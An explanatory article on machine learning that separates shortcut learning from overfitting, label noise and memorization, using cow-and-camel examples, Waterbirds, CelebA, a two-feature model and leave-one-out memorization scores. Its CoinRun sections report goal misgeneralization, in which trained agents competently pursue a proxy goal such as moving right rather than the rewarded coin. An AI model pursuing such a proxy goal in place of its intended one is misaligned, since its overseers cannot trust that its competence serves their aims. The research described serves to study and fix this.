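# How shortcut learning differs from overfitting, label noise and memorization

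## Four ways a trained model can go wrong

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a trained model to rely on a pattern that holds in its training data but breaks elsewhere, as when a program tells cows from camels by the ground they stand on. The term often appears alongside overfitting, label noise and memorization, because all four can help explain why a model that did well in development makes mistakes in use. Label noise is a property of the data, memorization concerns how a model fits a single example, overfitting concerns the gap between training and test error, and shortcut learning concerns which feature the model's rule uses. One model can have several of these problems at once.

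### Training and testing a classifier

A classifier is a program that assigns inputs, such as photographs, to categories. Its developers start with a training set, a collection of examples that each pair an input with a label naming its category. Statisticians treat these examples as random draws from a distribution, which describes all the input-and-label pairs that a given way of collecting data could produce and how often each kind occurs. Training adjusts the model's numerical parameters until its answers agree with the labels. The result is a decision rule, which *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines as a relationship between input and output. Many rules can fit the same training set, and some are much better than others.

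The usual way to choose among the rules a model could express is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) describes as a search for the rule with the lowest average loss on the training set. In the simplest case, the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is the error rate. The hope is that if the training set is large enough, average loss on it will be close to average loss on the distribution.

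Developers often modify ERM slightly, using regularization or early stopping, to make it harder for the model to match the training set perfectly. Regularization favours simpler rules, most commonly by penalizing large parameter values. For ResNet50, a standard image network, the penalty added to the loss is by default 0.0001 times the sum of the squared parameters. Early stopping ends training after a small number of passes through the data, before the model has fitted every example.

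To find out how well a rule does on new inputs, developers shuffle their data and keep part of it out of training. Because the shuffle is random, this part comes from the same distribution as the training set, and it is called an i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") held-out set. An out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) test uses data that differ systematically from the training data, such as photographs from another country.

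Shuffling data is a choice, and it discards information. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of MNIST, a well-known set of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers working under different conditions, but the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers. This also removed the evidence about which patterns hold from one writer to the next.

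### A thousand cows and camels

Arjovsky and colleagues also describe a thought experiment in which most photographs of cows show green pastures and most photographs of camels show deserts. A neural network trained on these photographs does well on similar ones but mislabels cows on a sandy beach, because it has learned to call green landscapes cows and beige ones camels.

The story is easier to use with numbers. Suppose the training set holds 1,000 photographs, 500 of cows and 500 of camels, all with correct labels. In 950 of them the animal has its usual background, grass for cows and sand for camels. In the other 50 the backgrounds are swapped: 25 cows stand on sand and 25 camels on grass. These 50 are exceptions, meaning correctly labelled examples on which the background points to the wrong label. (Papers also call them minority or bias-conflicting examples.)

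A lookup table that stores every training photograph with its label, and labels any other photograph by coin toss, has 0% error on the training set. Its error on a held-out set is 50%, because every photograph there is new.

A background rule labels an image "cow" if it shows grass and "camel" if it shows sand. It gets the 50 exceptions wrong, so its training error is 5%. A held-out set from the same distribution contains exceptions at about the same rate, so the error there is also about 5%, and a developer who looks only at these two figures has little reason to worry. If the rule is then used where half the cows stand on sand and half the camels on grass, its error is 50%, the same as the lookup table's. A rule based on the animal's shape would have made no mistakes on any of the three sets.

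### What the four terms mean

A model overfits when it fits accidents of the training sample, so that its error is higher on an i.i.d. held-out set than on the training set. The lookup table is the extreme case, with a gap of 50 percentage points. Because overfitting is defined by comparing average error on two sets, one error rate alone cannot show it, and it makes no sense to say that a model has overfitted a single photograph.

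Label noise means wrong labels in the data, present before anyone trains a model. Diochnos traces it to human error, ambiguous cases, faulty annotation pipelines, broken sensors and sometimes deliberate tampering. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) puts the share of wrong labels in real-world datasets at roughly 5%, based on earlier empirical studies. A model trained on such data may fit the wrong labels or ignore them.

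A model has memorized a training example if it gives the example's recorded label only because the example was in the training set. Feldman made this precise in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) by comparing models trained with and without the example. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) illustrates memorization with a cat photograph labeled "chair". A model trained on the photograph may answer "chair", but no model trained only on the rest of the data would. Memorized labels can also be correct, as all 1,000 are in the lookup table.

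Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, argue against treating memorization and overfitting as synonyms, partly because a model can fit its training data almost perfectly, including the noise, and still do well on new data. The word "memorization" can also be confusing because, for models that generate text or images, researchers usually use it to mean reproducing pieces of the training data, which is different from getting a label right.

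A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training set and on an i.i.d. held-out set but fails on o.o.d. tests where the intended rule works. The intended rule uses a core feature, here the animal, while the shortcut uses a spurious feature, here the background, that correlates with the label in the training data but may not elsewhere. Data can contain a spurious feature without the model having learned a shortcut. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "shortcut" only when a model bases its decisions on the spurious correlation.

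Which features count as spurious depends on the task. In an example from Steinmann and colleagues, a model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds by their bodies, so the scenery is spurious. If the task were to classify birds by habitat, the scenery would be relevant and the body spurious. Steinmann and colleagues also distinguish correlations that exist in the world from those that data collection creates. For example, waterbirds do appear near water more often than landbirds, whereas a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures is a result of how the pictures were gathered. In both cases, more data from the same source would show the same pattern, which distinguishes a shortcut from a pattern that arose by chance in one sample.

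Exceptions also differ from wrong labels. A photograph of a cow on sand labeled "cow" is an exception to the background rule, while a photograph of a cow on grass labeled "camel" is label noise. The rule's prediction differs from the recorded label in both cases, but it is wrong only for the cow on sand.

### Splitting the error into three parts

The lookup table and the background rule have the same error, 50%, once backgrounds are evenly mixed. They get there by different routes, and a piece of bookkeeping makes this visible:

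error in deployment = training error + (error on the training distribution − training error) + (error in deployment − error on the training distribution)

The equation holds because the middle terms cancel. An i.i.d. held-out set estimates the error on the training distribution. Overfitting shows up in the second part, the gap in error between the training set and the distribution it came from, while shortcuts show up in the third, the gap between that distribution and the deployment distribution. The three parts are 0, 50 and 0 percentage points for the lookup table, and 5, 0 and 45 for the background rule.

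In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) similarly split the drop in accuracy from an old test set to a new one. They built a new test set for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 points. With 10,000 new images, chance could account for about one point either way. Developers didn't seem to have tuned their models to the old test images, because the models with the best old scores tended to lose the least. Recht and colleagues concluded that most of the drop came from a difference between the two distributions, probably slightly harder images in the new set. The third part can therefore be large even when people work hard to keep it at zero, so a large third part doesn't by itself prove that a model has learned a shortcut.

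Label noise isn't one of the three parts, but it can change all of them. Suppose someone mislabels 20 of the 1,000 photographs at random, and the held-out set has the same rate of mistakes. The rule that uses the animal's shape now has an error of 2% on both sets, although it identifies every animal correctly. Diochnos therefore uses "risk" only for error against correct labels and calls error against the noisy labels a disagreement rate. If deployment error is measured against the true animal, the three parts for the shape rule are 2, 0 and −2. The lookup table still has a training error of 0% because it stores the 20 wrong labels.

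### Waterbirds and CelebA

Much of the research on shortcuts uses two image datasets that have the same structure as the cow-and-camel set. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first, Waterbirds, which consists of birds cut out of photographs in an older dataset, CUB, and pasted onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each kind appear on the matching background. Label and background define four groups: 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. The exceptions are the landbirds on water and the waterbirds on land, which make up 240 of the 4,795 photographs.

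The Waterbirds test set has a different mix, with 2,255 landbirds on each background and 642 waterbirds on each, according to *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark of methods for steering image models. This makes it an o.o.d. test with respect to backgrounds. But when Sagawa and colleagues report average accuracy, they weight the four groups by their share of the training set, so the average estimates i.i.d. accuracy. A rule that used only the background would score 95% on that weighted average and 50% if every test photograph counted equally.

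CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits. Sagawa and colleagues turned it into a shortcut problem by making hair colour (blond or dark) the label and gender the spurious feature. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (2026) notes that 94% of the images labelled "blond" show women. Blond men are the smallest of the four groups defined by hair colour and gender, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. The correlation comes from the photographs themselves, not from pasting images together, and the test set is skewed in the same way.

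Average accuracy can hide poor performance on small groups, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the combination of label and spurious feature that the model handles worst. For the background rule it is 0%. Real networks fall in between. Sagawa and colleagues trained models with ordinary ERM until they fitted nearly every training image. On Waterbirds, average test accuracy was 97.3% and worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. On CelebA, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%.

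Worst-group accuracy varies a good deal with the training set-up. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, trained the same type of network on Waterbirds with early stopping and got 74.9% in the worst group. When they removed the exceptions from the training set, accuracy in that group fell to 33.4%, so those 240 photographs had done much to stop the network from relying on the background. They also tested Qwen3-VL-Thinking, a general model for images and text, without training it on Waterbirds. Instructed to ignore the background, it scored 86.5% overall and 70.6% in its worst group. Low worst-group accuracy is a reason to suspect a shortcut, but a group can also be hard for other reasons, such as unusual species or poor labels.

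Both datasets may well have poor labels. *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020) reports that about 4% of the species labels in CUB are wrong, although confusing two species of gull would leave the Waterbirds label correct. In CelebA, the error rate varies widely by attribute. For gray hair, *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022) reports errors in 3.78% of the images marked as lacking it and 17% of those marked as having it.

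| Failure | What sort of thing it is | In the cow-and-camel set | Where it shows up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | A gap between two error rates | The lookup table: 0% on the training set, 50% held out | Second part of the error: training set against i.i.d. held-out set |
| Label noise | A property of the data | A cow with the label "camel" | In the labels themselves, when someone checks them again |
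| Memorization | The way a model fits one example | The stored answer for a single photograph | In a comparison of models trained with and without the example |
| Shortcut | A rule that uses a spurious feature | The background rule: 5% on both sets, 50% with mixed backgrounds | Third part of the error: o.o.d. tests and worst-group accuracy |

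## The view that shortcuts and overfitting are separate failures

A lookup table fails on any new photograph, while a rule based on the background fails only when the backgrounds change. Geirhos and colleagues build a general scheme on this difference. Overfitting and shortcuts cannot overlap in it, because a rule counts as a shortcut only if it passes the test that exposes overfitting.

### Stars and moons

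The scheme classifies every rule a model could implement, most of them useless, by whether it works on the training set, an i.i.d. held-out set and o.o.d. tests. A rule that works on the training set but fails on the i.i.d. set has overfitted. A rule that works on both but fails on o.o.d. tests is a shortcut. A rule that works on all three, as few do, is the intended solution.

Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a toy dataset of white stars and moons. In the training images, stars always sit at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network with three fully connected layers learned the task and easily classified new images with the same layout. When location no longer predicted category, its accuracy fell to random guessing.

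The network had learned where stars appear. It could also have learned their shape, or counted white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. Nothing in the training images favours one of these rules over the others, and neither does a held-out set with the same layout. Five possible rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Training set | I.i.d. held-out set | Objects moved | Objects resized | Verdict |
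|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "star" if any pixel is white | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Not a solution |
| Look up the stored answer, otherwise guess | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails | Overfitting |
| Go by location | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Shortcut |
| Count white pixels | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | Shortcut |
| Go by shape | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Intended solution |

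The network's design determined the choice here. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, could not have used location in this way.

The main argument for treating the two failures separately is that the rules behave differently on new data. The stored answers are useless for any image outside the training set, while the location rule works on any number of new stars and moons, as long as they appear in their usual corners. Geirhos and colleagues describe shortcut learning as a failure to generalize in the intended direction, rather than a failure to generalize at all. They give the example of image networks that confidently label an abstract pattern of curves "guitar". Such a network has generalized far beyond its training photographs, but to images that people wouldn't call guitars.

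More data also affects the two failures differently. Geirhos and colleagues cite a program that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from other hospitals. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance by a metal token on the scan, and could then make a reasonable guess from that hospital's pneumonia rate. Another 100,000 scans from the same hospitals would show the same tokens. Geirhos and colleagues argue that even very large datasets contain many opportunities for shortcuts.

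The scheme simplifies how real models behave. In it, each rule either passes or fails, but the background rule for cows and camels gets 5% of the training set wrong, so it does not strictly solve that set. A network can also use a shortcut for most images and memorize the exceptions, which puts it partly in both categories. The scheme also depends on someone deciding which solution is the intended one. For these reasons, it is better suited to sorting rules than to sorting whole networks, which takes more care.

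### What a held-out set can estimate

Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021), in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, say that shortcut learning cannot "be reduced to overfitting the training data". They argue that a test set from the training distribution is enough to estimate overfitting, but whether a rule is a shortcut depends on all the data the model might ever have to handle, which no developer has. Even an out-of-distribution test covers only the changes its developers thought of. For example, the pixel-counting rule would get a perfect score on a test that moved the stars and moons around but never resized them.

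Dagaev and colleagues trained ResNet-56, a fairly deep image network, on a version of MNIST in which colour identifies the digit. Its accuracy was 99.9% on new coloured digits and 38.4% on ordinary ones. Since training accuracy cannot exceed 100%, overfitting accounts for at most 0.1 points of error, whereas accuracy fell 61.5 points without the colour cue. Some of that drop may have come from the ordinary digits looking unfamiliar. The network had also learned something about shape, because guessing among ten digits would give only 10% accuracy.

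Dagaev and colleagues also trained a softmax regression, one of the simplest classifiers, on the same coloured digits, and it came within 2.9 points of ResNet-56. They suggest treating such a close result as a warning that the large network may be relying on a shortcut. The warning needs a follow-up test, because an easy task without any shortcut would produce the same result. The usual advice about overfitting is to distrust rules that are too complicated, whereas Dagaev and colleagues distrust rules that are too simple for the problem.

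They then trained a large network on pairs of categories from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. They planted a shortcut, such as a short red or blue line in the corner, in 30% of the training images, and gave less weight to images that were easy for a small network. This improved the large network's accuracy on images where the shortcut pointed to the wrong category, but slightly lowered its accuracy on i.i.d. images. If shortcuts were a form of overfitting in the strict sense, reducing reliance on them should have raised i.i.d. accuracy.

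### A model with two features

In the stars-and-moons data, location always predicts the category. Most real spurious features have exceptions, and enough exceptions might steer training back to the core feature. In *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, Li (2026) works out when this happens in a model small enough to solve exactly.

Each example has a label, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two features, each also +1 or −1. The core feature matches the label with probability (1 + γ)/2, and the spurious feature matches it with probability (1 + ρ)/2, where γ and ρ are the features' strengths. A strength of 1 means the feature always matches, 0 means it matches half the time, and a negative strength means it is usually wrong. The core feature's strength is the same everywhere, but ρ can vary between what Li calls families, such as hospitals. Only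 the average of ρ over the training families matters for training. Given the label, the two features err independently.

Li's simulations use γ = 0.55 and an average training ρ of 0.80. The core feature then matches the label in 77.5% of examples, so a rule that follows it has an error of 22.5%. The spurious feature matches in 90%, so the shortcut has an error of 10%. The two features disagree in 28% of all examples, made up of 20.25% where the spurious feature is right and 7.75% where the core feature is right. Following the spurious feature is therefore better when they disagree, and both features give the same prediction when they agree. No rule based on these two features can have an error below 10% on the training distribution, so the shortcut is the best such rule.

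For other values, the shortcut's advantage in training error is (ρ − γ)/2. It is positive exactly when ρ is greater than γ.

Regularization does not change this. Li's classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and answers with the sign of the sum. Training minimizes average logistic loss, a smooth stand-in for the error rate, plus a ridge penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Suppose that the core feature has the larger weight, and swap the two weights. The penalty stays the same, because the sum of squares does. The average loss falls by

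(ρ − γ)/2 × (core weight − spurious weight)

which is positive whenever ρ exceeds γ. Swapping therefore improves any solution that favours the core feature, so the best solution must favour the spurious one. A heavier penalty shrinks both weights but never reverses their order, and the order decides every case in which the features disagree. In real networks, where some features are harder to compute than others, weight decay may do more than this.

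Whether the shortcut does harm depends on where the classifier is used. In a family with ρ = 0.70, its error is 15%, which is 5 points higher than in training but still lower than the core rule's 22.5%. In a family with ρ = −0.30, its error is 65%, worse than chance. The two rules have equal error at ρ = 0.55, the strength of the core feature. The classifier and its training set are the same in every family, so a developer could not tell from its training error or its i.i.d. error which outcome to expect.

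Li also gives a result for finite samples. Suppose that a developer measures the error of both rules on n training examples and picks the better one. With Δ = ρ − γ, the probability of picking the shortcut is at least

1 − exp(−nΔ²/8)

The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. With Δ = 0.25, it guarantees a probability of at least 54% for 100 examples, 99.1% for 600 and 99.96% for 1,000. These bounds are conservative. A normal approximation puts the actual probability for 100 examples at about 99%.

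Extra data has the opposite effect on overfitting. The shortcut's measured error will typically be about 3 percentage points away from its true value of 10% on a sample of 100, but only about 0.3 points away on a sample of 10,000. A larger sample thus removes the chance deviations that cause overfitting, which were the only thing that might have led the developer to pick the core rule by mistake.

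Li makes only modest claims for the model, which has two binary features with independent errors. If the core feature is perfect (γ = 1) and the spurious feature is not, training still gives the spurious feature some weight, but always less than the core feature, and the classifier makes no errors in any family. The model therefore explains shortcuts only when the core feature is itself unreliable. Shape perfectly distinguished stars from moons, yet the network used location anyway. Something other than predictive strength must have caused this, probably how easy each feature was to learn.

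The same limit affects a definition in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), which counts a feature as spurious if it adds information about the target beyond what the core feature provides during training, but adds none in deployment. Li's noisy case largely fits this definition, but the location of a star does not, because anyone who knows the shape learns nothing more about the target from the location. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) says that the field still has no single formal definition of a shortcut feature. Shortcut learning remains separate from overfitting under either definition, since both compare training with deployment and neither depends on sample size.

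### The coin at the end of the level

The video game CoinRun has produced clear examples of both failures. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, designed it to measure overfitting in agents, which are programs that choose one action after another. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In CoinRun, a character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles and monsters to a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward. A generator can produce as many random levels as needed.

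Overfitting should shrink with more training data or regularization, and it did when Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on fixed sets of levels and tested them on new ones from the same generator. With 100 training levels, their basic network solved 99.5% of the training levels and 66.8% of the new ones, a gap of almost 33 points. With 16,000, it solved 89.2% and 87.6%, a gap of less than 2. In a separate experiment with 500 levels, a penalty on large weights and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, each narrowed the gap.

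In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 CoinRun levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agent still competently reached the right-hand end of the level, but it usually went past the coin. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in the new setting but behaves as if it had a different goal from the one it was rewarded for. They contrast it with a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

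In their account, goal misgeneralization requires varied training levels. When the levels are too few or too alike, agents tend to memorize sequences of moves that fail on other levels. Only an agent that can handle new levels can reliably reach the wrong place in them. The variety that prevents overfitting therefore does not prevent goal misgeneralization, and it makes that failure easier to see.

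To find out what the agent was heading for, Langosco and colleagues also made the wall at the end of the level permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The agent's critic, the component that estimates how much reward is still to come, gave its highest estimates near the end wall, and having a coin in view made no discernible difference to them. So the part of the agent that chooses its moves had learned a different proxy for the coin (moving right) than the critic had (being near the end wall).

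To distinguish goals from capabilities precisely, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path: the agent is pursuing a goal, or it is reacting to its surroundings in fixed ways. In a simple grid world, the goal explanation got a probability of 0.9999 for paths that led to the goal's old position and 0.07 for paths on which the agent moved at random until it hit a memorized route. Because they constructed these paths to fit the two descriptions, the result shows only that the definition can separate clear cases, and trained agents may not always fit one description so clearly.

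### Later work on misplaced goals

A raw success rate can make the problem look smaller than it is. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, and their agent got the misplaced coin in 59.13% of levels. A program that only moved right, with random jumps, got it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues think the difference may come entirely from the agent avoiding monsters and lava. Their own method used images from the new levels, without any reward, to produce two candidate goals. After a person chose one, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels.

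Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that a CoinRun agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. If so, nothing in that state would distinguish a misplaced coin from ordinary scenery. The agent did better when it could ask a supervisor for help, but with methods that used its internal state to decide when to ask, it asked only after making mistakes.

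A small change to the training levels can prevent the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

Other games have needed more. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three maze games in which most training levels reward the intended goal and a proxy equally. In one, a mouse has to find cheese that is usually in the top left corner. With ordinary training, agents in two of the games kept following the proxy until about 10% of the levels separated the two goals. In the third, 1% was enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues attribute the threshold to how little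 reward an agent loses by pursuing the proxy. If it loses reward on only one level in a thousand, its average reward is within a tenth of a percent of the best possible, and training may never close so small a gap.

They therefore tried methods that keep returning to levels with high regret, where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. The proxy fails on these levels. In the cheese game, all the regret-based methods worked when only 1% of the levels separated the goals. The methods were less dependable in a harder game with keys and chests, where the best possible result is difficult to estimate, and one of them did worse than ordinary training. The comparison still helps distinguish the failures, because changing which levels the agent trained on improved results even though the generator stayed the same.

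Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how consistent such unintended goals are. They trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes, some of them in two stages with different objects. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes absent from training. For each agent, they gave every object a single score, and the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of held-out pairs. The training did not require this consistency, which is hard to explain if the agents had merely stored incidental details of particular mazes. Agents trained in two stages often kept their preferences from the first stage after the second.

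Predicting the direction of the mistake across different set-ups is harder. Brown and Young's agents tended to rely more on shape than colour. An agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to reach a yellow line relied more on colour, choosing a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

### Overfitting to a distribution

Many researchers would say that all these agents overfitted. Cobbe and colleagues summarize earlier work on game levels as showing that agents "overfit to a particular training distribution". *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applies the word to agents that connect reward with spurious features of what they observe. *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likewise applies it to reliance on any misleading signal that accompanies progress in training but not on new levels. In this usage, taking a shortcut is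 overfitting to a distribution or an environment, so the term "shortcut" adds little.

The wider usage makes sense when the environments are a sample. Suppose, in Li's model with γ = 0.55, that a token goes with pneumonia in half of all hospitals (ρ = 0.80) and with its absence in the other half (ρ = −0.80). A model trained on scans from one hospital will always rely on the token. With equal numbers of scans from four randomly chosen hospitals, it will rely on the token only if all four are of the same kind, which happens one time in eight. With ten hospitals, the chance that it relies on the token is about 2%. The shortcut here is an accident of a small sample of hospitals. Scans from hospitals kept out of training would expose it, just as held-out photographs expose a lookup table.

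*Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* studies problems in which the underlying task stays fixed while its appearance to the agent varies. For a simple one-step control problem, it proves that ordinary training from a random start must leave a gap between training and test performance. If the test appearances come from the same distribution as the training ones, this is also overfitting in the strict sense, with appearances in place of examples.

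But the wider usage doesn't distinguish between too few examples and too few environments. In the hospital example, data from ten more hospitals would help, but ten thousand more scans from the first one would not, and "the model has overfitted" describes both shortages equally well. Counting environments isn't enough either. Every CoinRun level is a separate environment, and Langosco and colleagues used 100,000 of them. Held-out levels from the same generator would not have revealed the problem, because the generator always puts the coin at the end.

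The word "overfitting" also suggests that the sample was unrepresentative, which is only sometimes true. "Overfitting to the dataset" fairly describes a model that relies on the photographer's signature in the example from Steinmann and colleagues, because the signature is an accident of how the data was collected. But cows mostly do stand on grass, and even a perfectly representative sample of the world's cow photographs would show them there. In Li's example, the shortcut is the best possible rule for the training distribution, so a model that uses it has learned that distribution correctly.

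The name people give a failure can affect how they try to fix it. A developer who hears that the CoinRun agent has overfitted will probably generate more levels, as Cobbe and colleagues did with good results. Moving the coin in 2,000 of the 100,000 existing levels would be more useful for getting the agent to the coin.

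## The view that memorization is often harmless

Neural networks memorize some of their training examples, but they also learn general rules and can be very accurate on new data. Many researchers have concluded that memorization is often harmless, and that storing rare examples can even improve a model.

### Memorizing, fitting noise and overfitting

Fitting noise, which means reproducing wrong labels from the training set, usually requires memorization, because nothing else in the data predicts those labels. But if one annotator labelled every calf "camel", a model could learn this mistake from the calves as a group, and would then mislabel even calves it had never seen.

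Memorizing training examples or fitting noise does not have to make a model worse. Suppose that one classifier fits every training photograph and gets 6% of held-out photographs wrong, while another gets 8% wrong on both sets. Only the first has overfitted, because its error is higher on held-out photographs than on training photographs, but it is still the better classifier. Memorization is harmful if the model would have done better on new data without it, and the size of the gap between training and held-out error does not show whether it would have.

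Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* why a model that fits every label, including wrong ones, must have a gap between its accuracy on training data and on new data. If 2% of labels are wrong at random, no rule can match more than 98% of new labels, so a model with no training errors has a gap of at least 2 percentage points, even if it correctly identifies every new animal. Fitting noise without doing worse on new data is usually called "benign overfitting", but Sterkenburg and colleagues prefer "benign interpolation" because "overfitting" already suggests bad results.

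### Networks trained on random labels

In 2016, the standard explanations of why neural networks work on new data assumed that their design or training limited what they could fit. That year, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested this assumption in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They first trained a small version of Inception, an image network, on CIFAR-10 with its true labels. It fitted all the training photographs and got 85.75% of the test photographs right. They then replaced every training label with a random one and trained the same network again with the same settings. It still fitted all the training photographs, but its test accuracy fell to 9.78%, about what guessing among ten categories would give.

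Zhang and colleagues randomized the labels on ImageNet, and an Inception network still fitted 95.20% of about a million labels. Fitting random labels took only a little longer than fitting true ones. When the researchers randomized only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted every label, but test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. The networks could evidently learn whatever pattern remained and memorize the rest.

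These results ruled out the simple explanation that networks succeed on new photographs because they can express only a few rules. If that were true, fitting 50,000 labels would be good evidence that a network had found a real pattern. But the fit provides no such evidence, because the network can fit any 50,000 labels.

The experiment didn't show that networks treat ordinary data the same way, and Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) found important differences in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*. They trained a network 100 times, each time from a different random starting point and for a single pass through the data. With real data, the network consistently got some examples right and others wrong, as one would expect if the easy examples shared patterns. With random inputs, all examples were about equally hard.

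Arpit and colleagues also replaced between 20% and 80% of the labels with random ones. Accuracy on clean held-out data peaked before the networks had fitted most of the training set, then fell as they fitted the random labels. The networks had learned the shared patterns before the noise, which is the usual argument for early stopping. Fitting the noise therefore did some harm in these experiments, where many of the labels were random.

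Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 networks on CIFAR-10 with the same random labels, varying only the random initial parameters. By the end of training, the networks agreed almost perfectly on the training images, but on new images they had become more confident and disagreed with one another more. Twenty networks trained on the true labels mostly agreed on new images as well.

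This rules out one simple account of memorization, in which every network gives a new image the label of the most similar training image by some shared measure of similarity, because such networks would agree. An earlier paper, *Neural Network Memorization Dissection* (2019), had concluded that networks have "one way to learn and N ways to memorize". Agreement probably can't distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule, though, since networks that all relied on the background would give a cow on sand the same wrong label.

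Memorizing networks aren't quite lookup tables either. In a lookup table, storing one example has no effect on storing another. Attri and Guth found that the number of times a network had to see each example before it had fitted 95% of them fell as the training set grew, roughly as

a + b/n

where n is the number of examples. For random labels, with batch size and learning rate held fixed, a was about 35 and b about 75,000. That works out at about 59 presentations of each example for a set of 3,125 and 36 for a set of 50,000. The same thing happened when the images were random pixels, so shared features of natural photographs cannot be the whole explanation. Attri and Guth do not know the cause, and they ran each configuration only once. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) had already found that such networks pick up properties of the inputs, which can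 help or hinder them if they later train on another task.

### The leave-one-out score

Random labels force a network to memorize. With ordinary data, researchers need a way to tell which examples it has memorized. Feldman's comparison of models trained with and without an example gives each example a score:

score = P(recorded label, trained on the full set) − P(recorded label, trained on the set without this example)

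Each P is the probability that the trained model gives the example its recorded label. It is a probability because training involves chance, for instance in the starting values. An example counts as memorized if its score exceeds a threshold, such as 0.5.

Suppose that a developer trains many models on photographs of cows and camels and gets these results for four of the photographs:

| Photograph | Recorded label | Models that give this label, trained with the photograph | Trained without it | Score |
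|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary cow on grass | Cow | 100% | 99% | 0.01 |
| Another ordinary cow on grass | Camel | 97% | 1% | 0.96 |
| The only cow seen from directly above | Cow | 98% | 8% | 0.90 |
| One of many calves labelled "camel" | Camel | 99% | 96% | 0.03 |

The mislabelled cow and the cow seen from above both score high, but only the first is noise. The calf's label is also wrong, but its score is low because the other calves have the same wrong label. A high score therefore means that the model could not predict the label from the rest of the data, whether or not the label is correct. *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on memorization, notes that this score cannot separate useful rare examples from mislabelled ones. The useful ones also help the model with at least one test example.

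The scores are directly related to overfitting because their average over the training set equals, in expectation, the gap between training and held-out accuracy. The first probability averages to the training accuracy, and the second averages to the accuracy on examples left out of training. For the lookup table, every photograph scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the gap is 50 percentage points.

Every photograph scores 0 under the background rule, because removing one doesn't change the rule. Either way, the rule gets the 50 exceptions wrong and the other 950 photographs right. A model can therefore rely entirely on a shortcut without memorizing anything.

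### Why storing rare examples can help

Feldman argues that accurate learning can require memorization. He treats each category as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as cows in fields and cows in barns. A few of these are common, and a long tail of others, such as cows seen from the air, are rare. A model may be unable to classify a rare kind correctly until it has seen at least one example of it.

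Suppose a training set of 1,000 photographs contains one aerial view of a cow. If about one in 1,000 photographs in general is like this, memorizing the example could improve accuracy on new data by about 0.1 percentage points. If such views are one in a million and this one turned up by luck, memorizing it gains almost nothing. The learner can't tell from one photograph which is true. If the data have a long tail, enough of these single examples are worth memorizing that the best policy is to memorize them all, including the useless ones.

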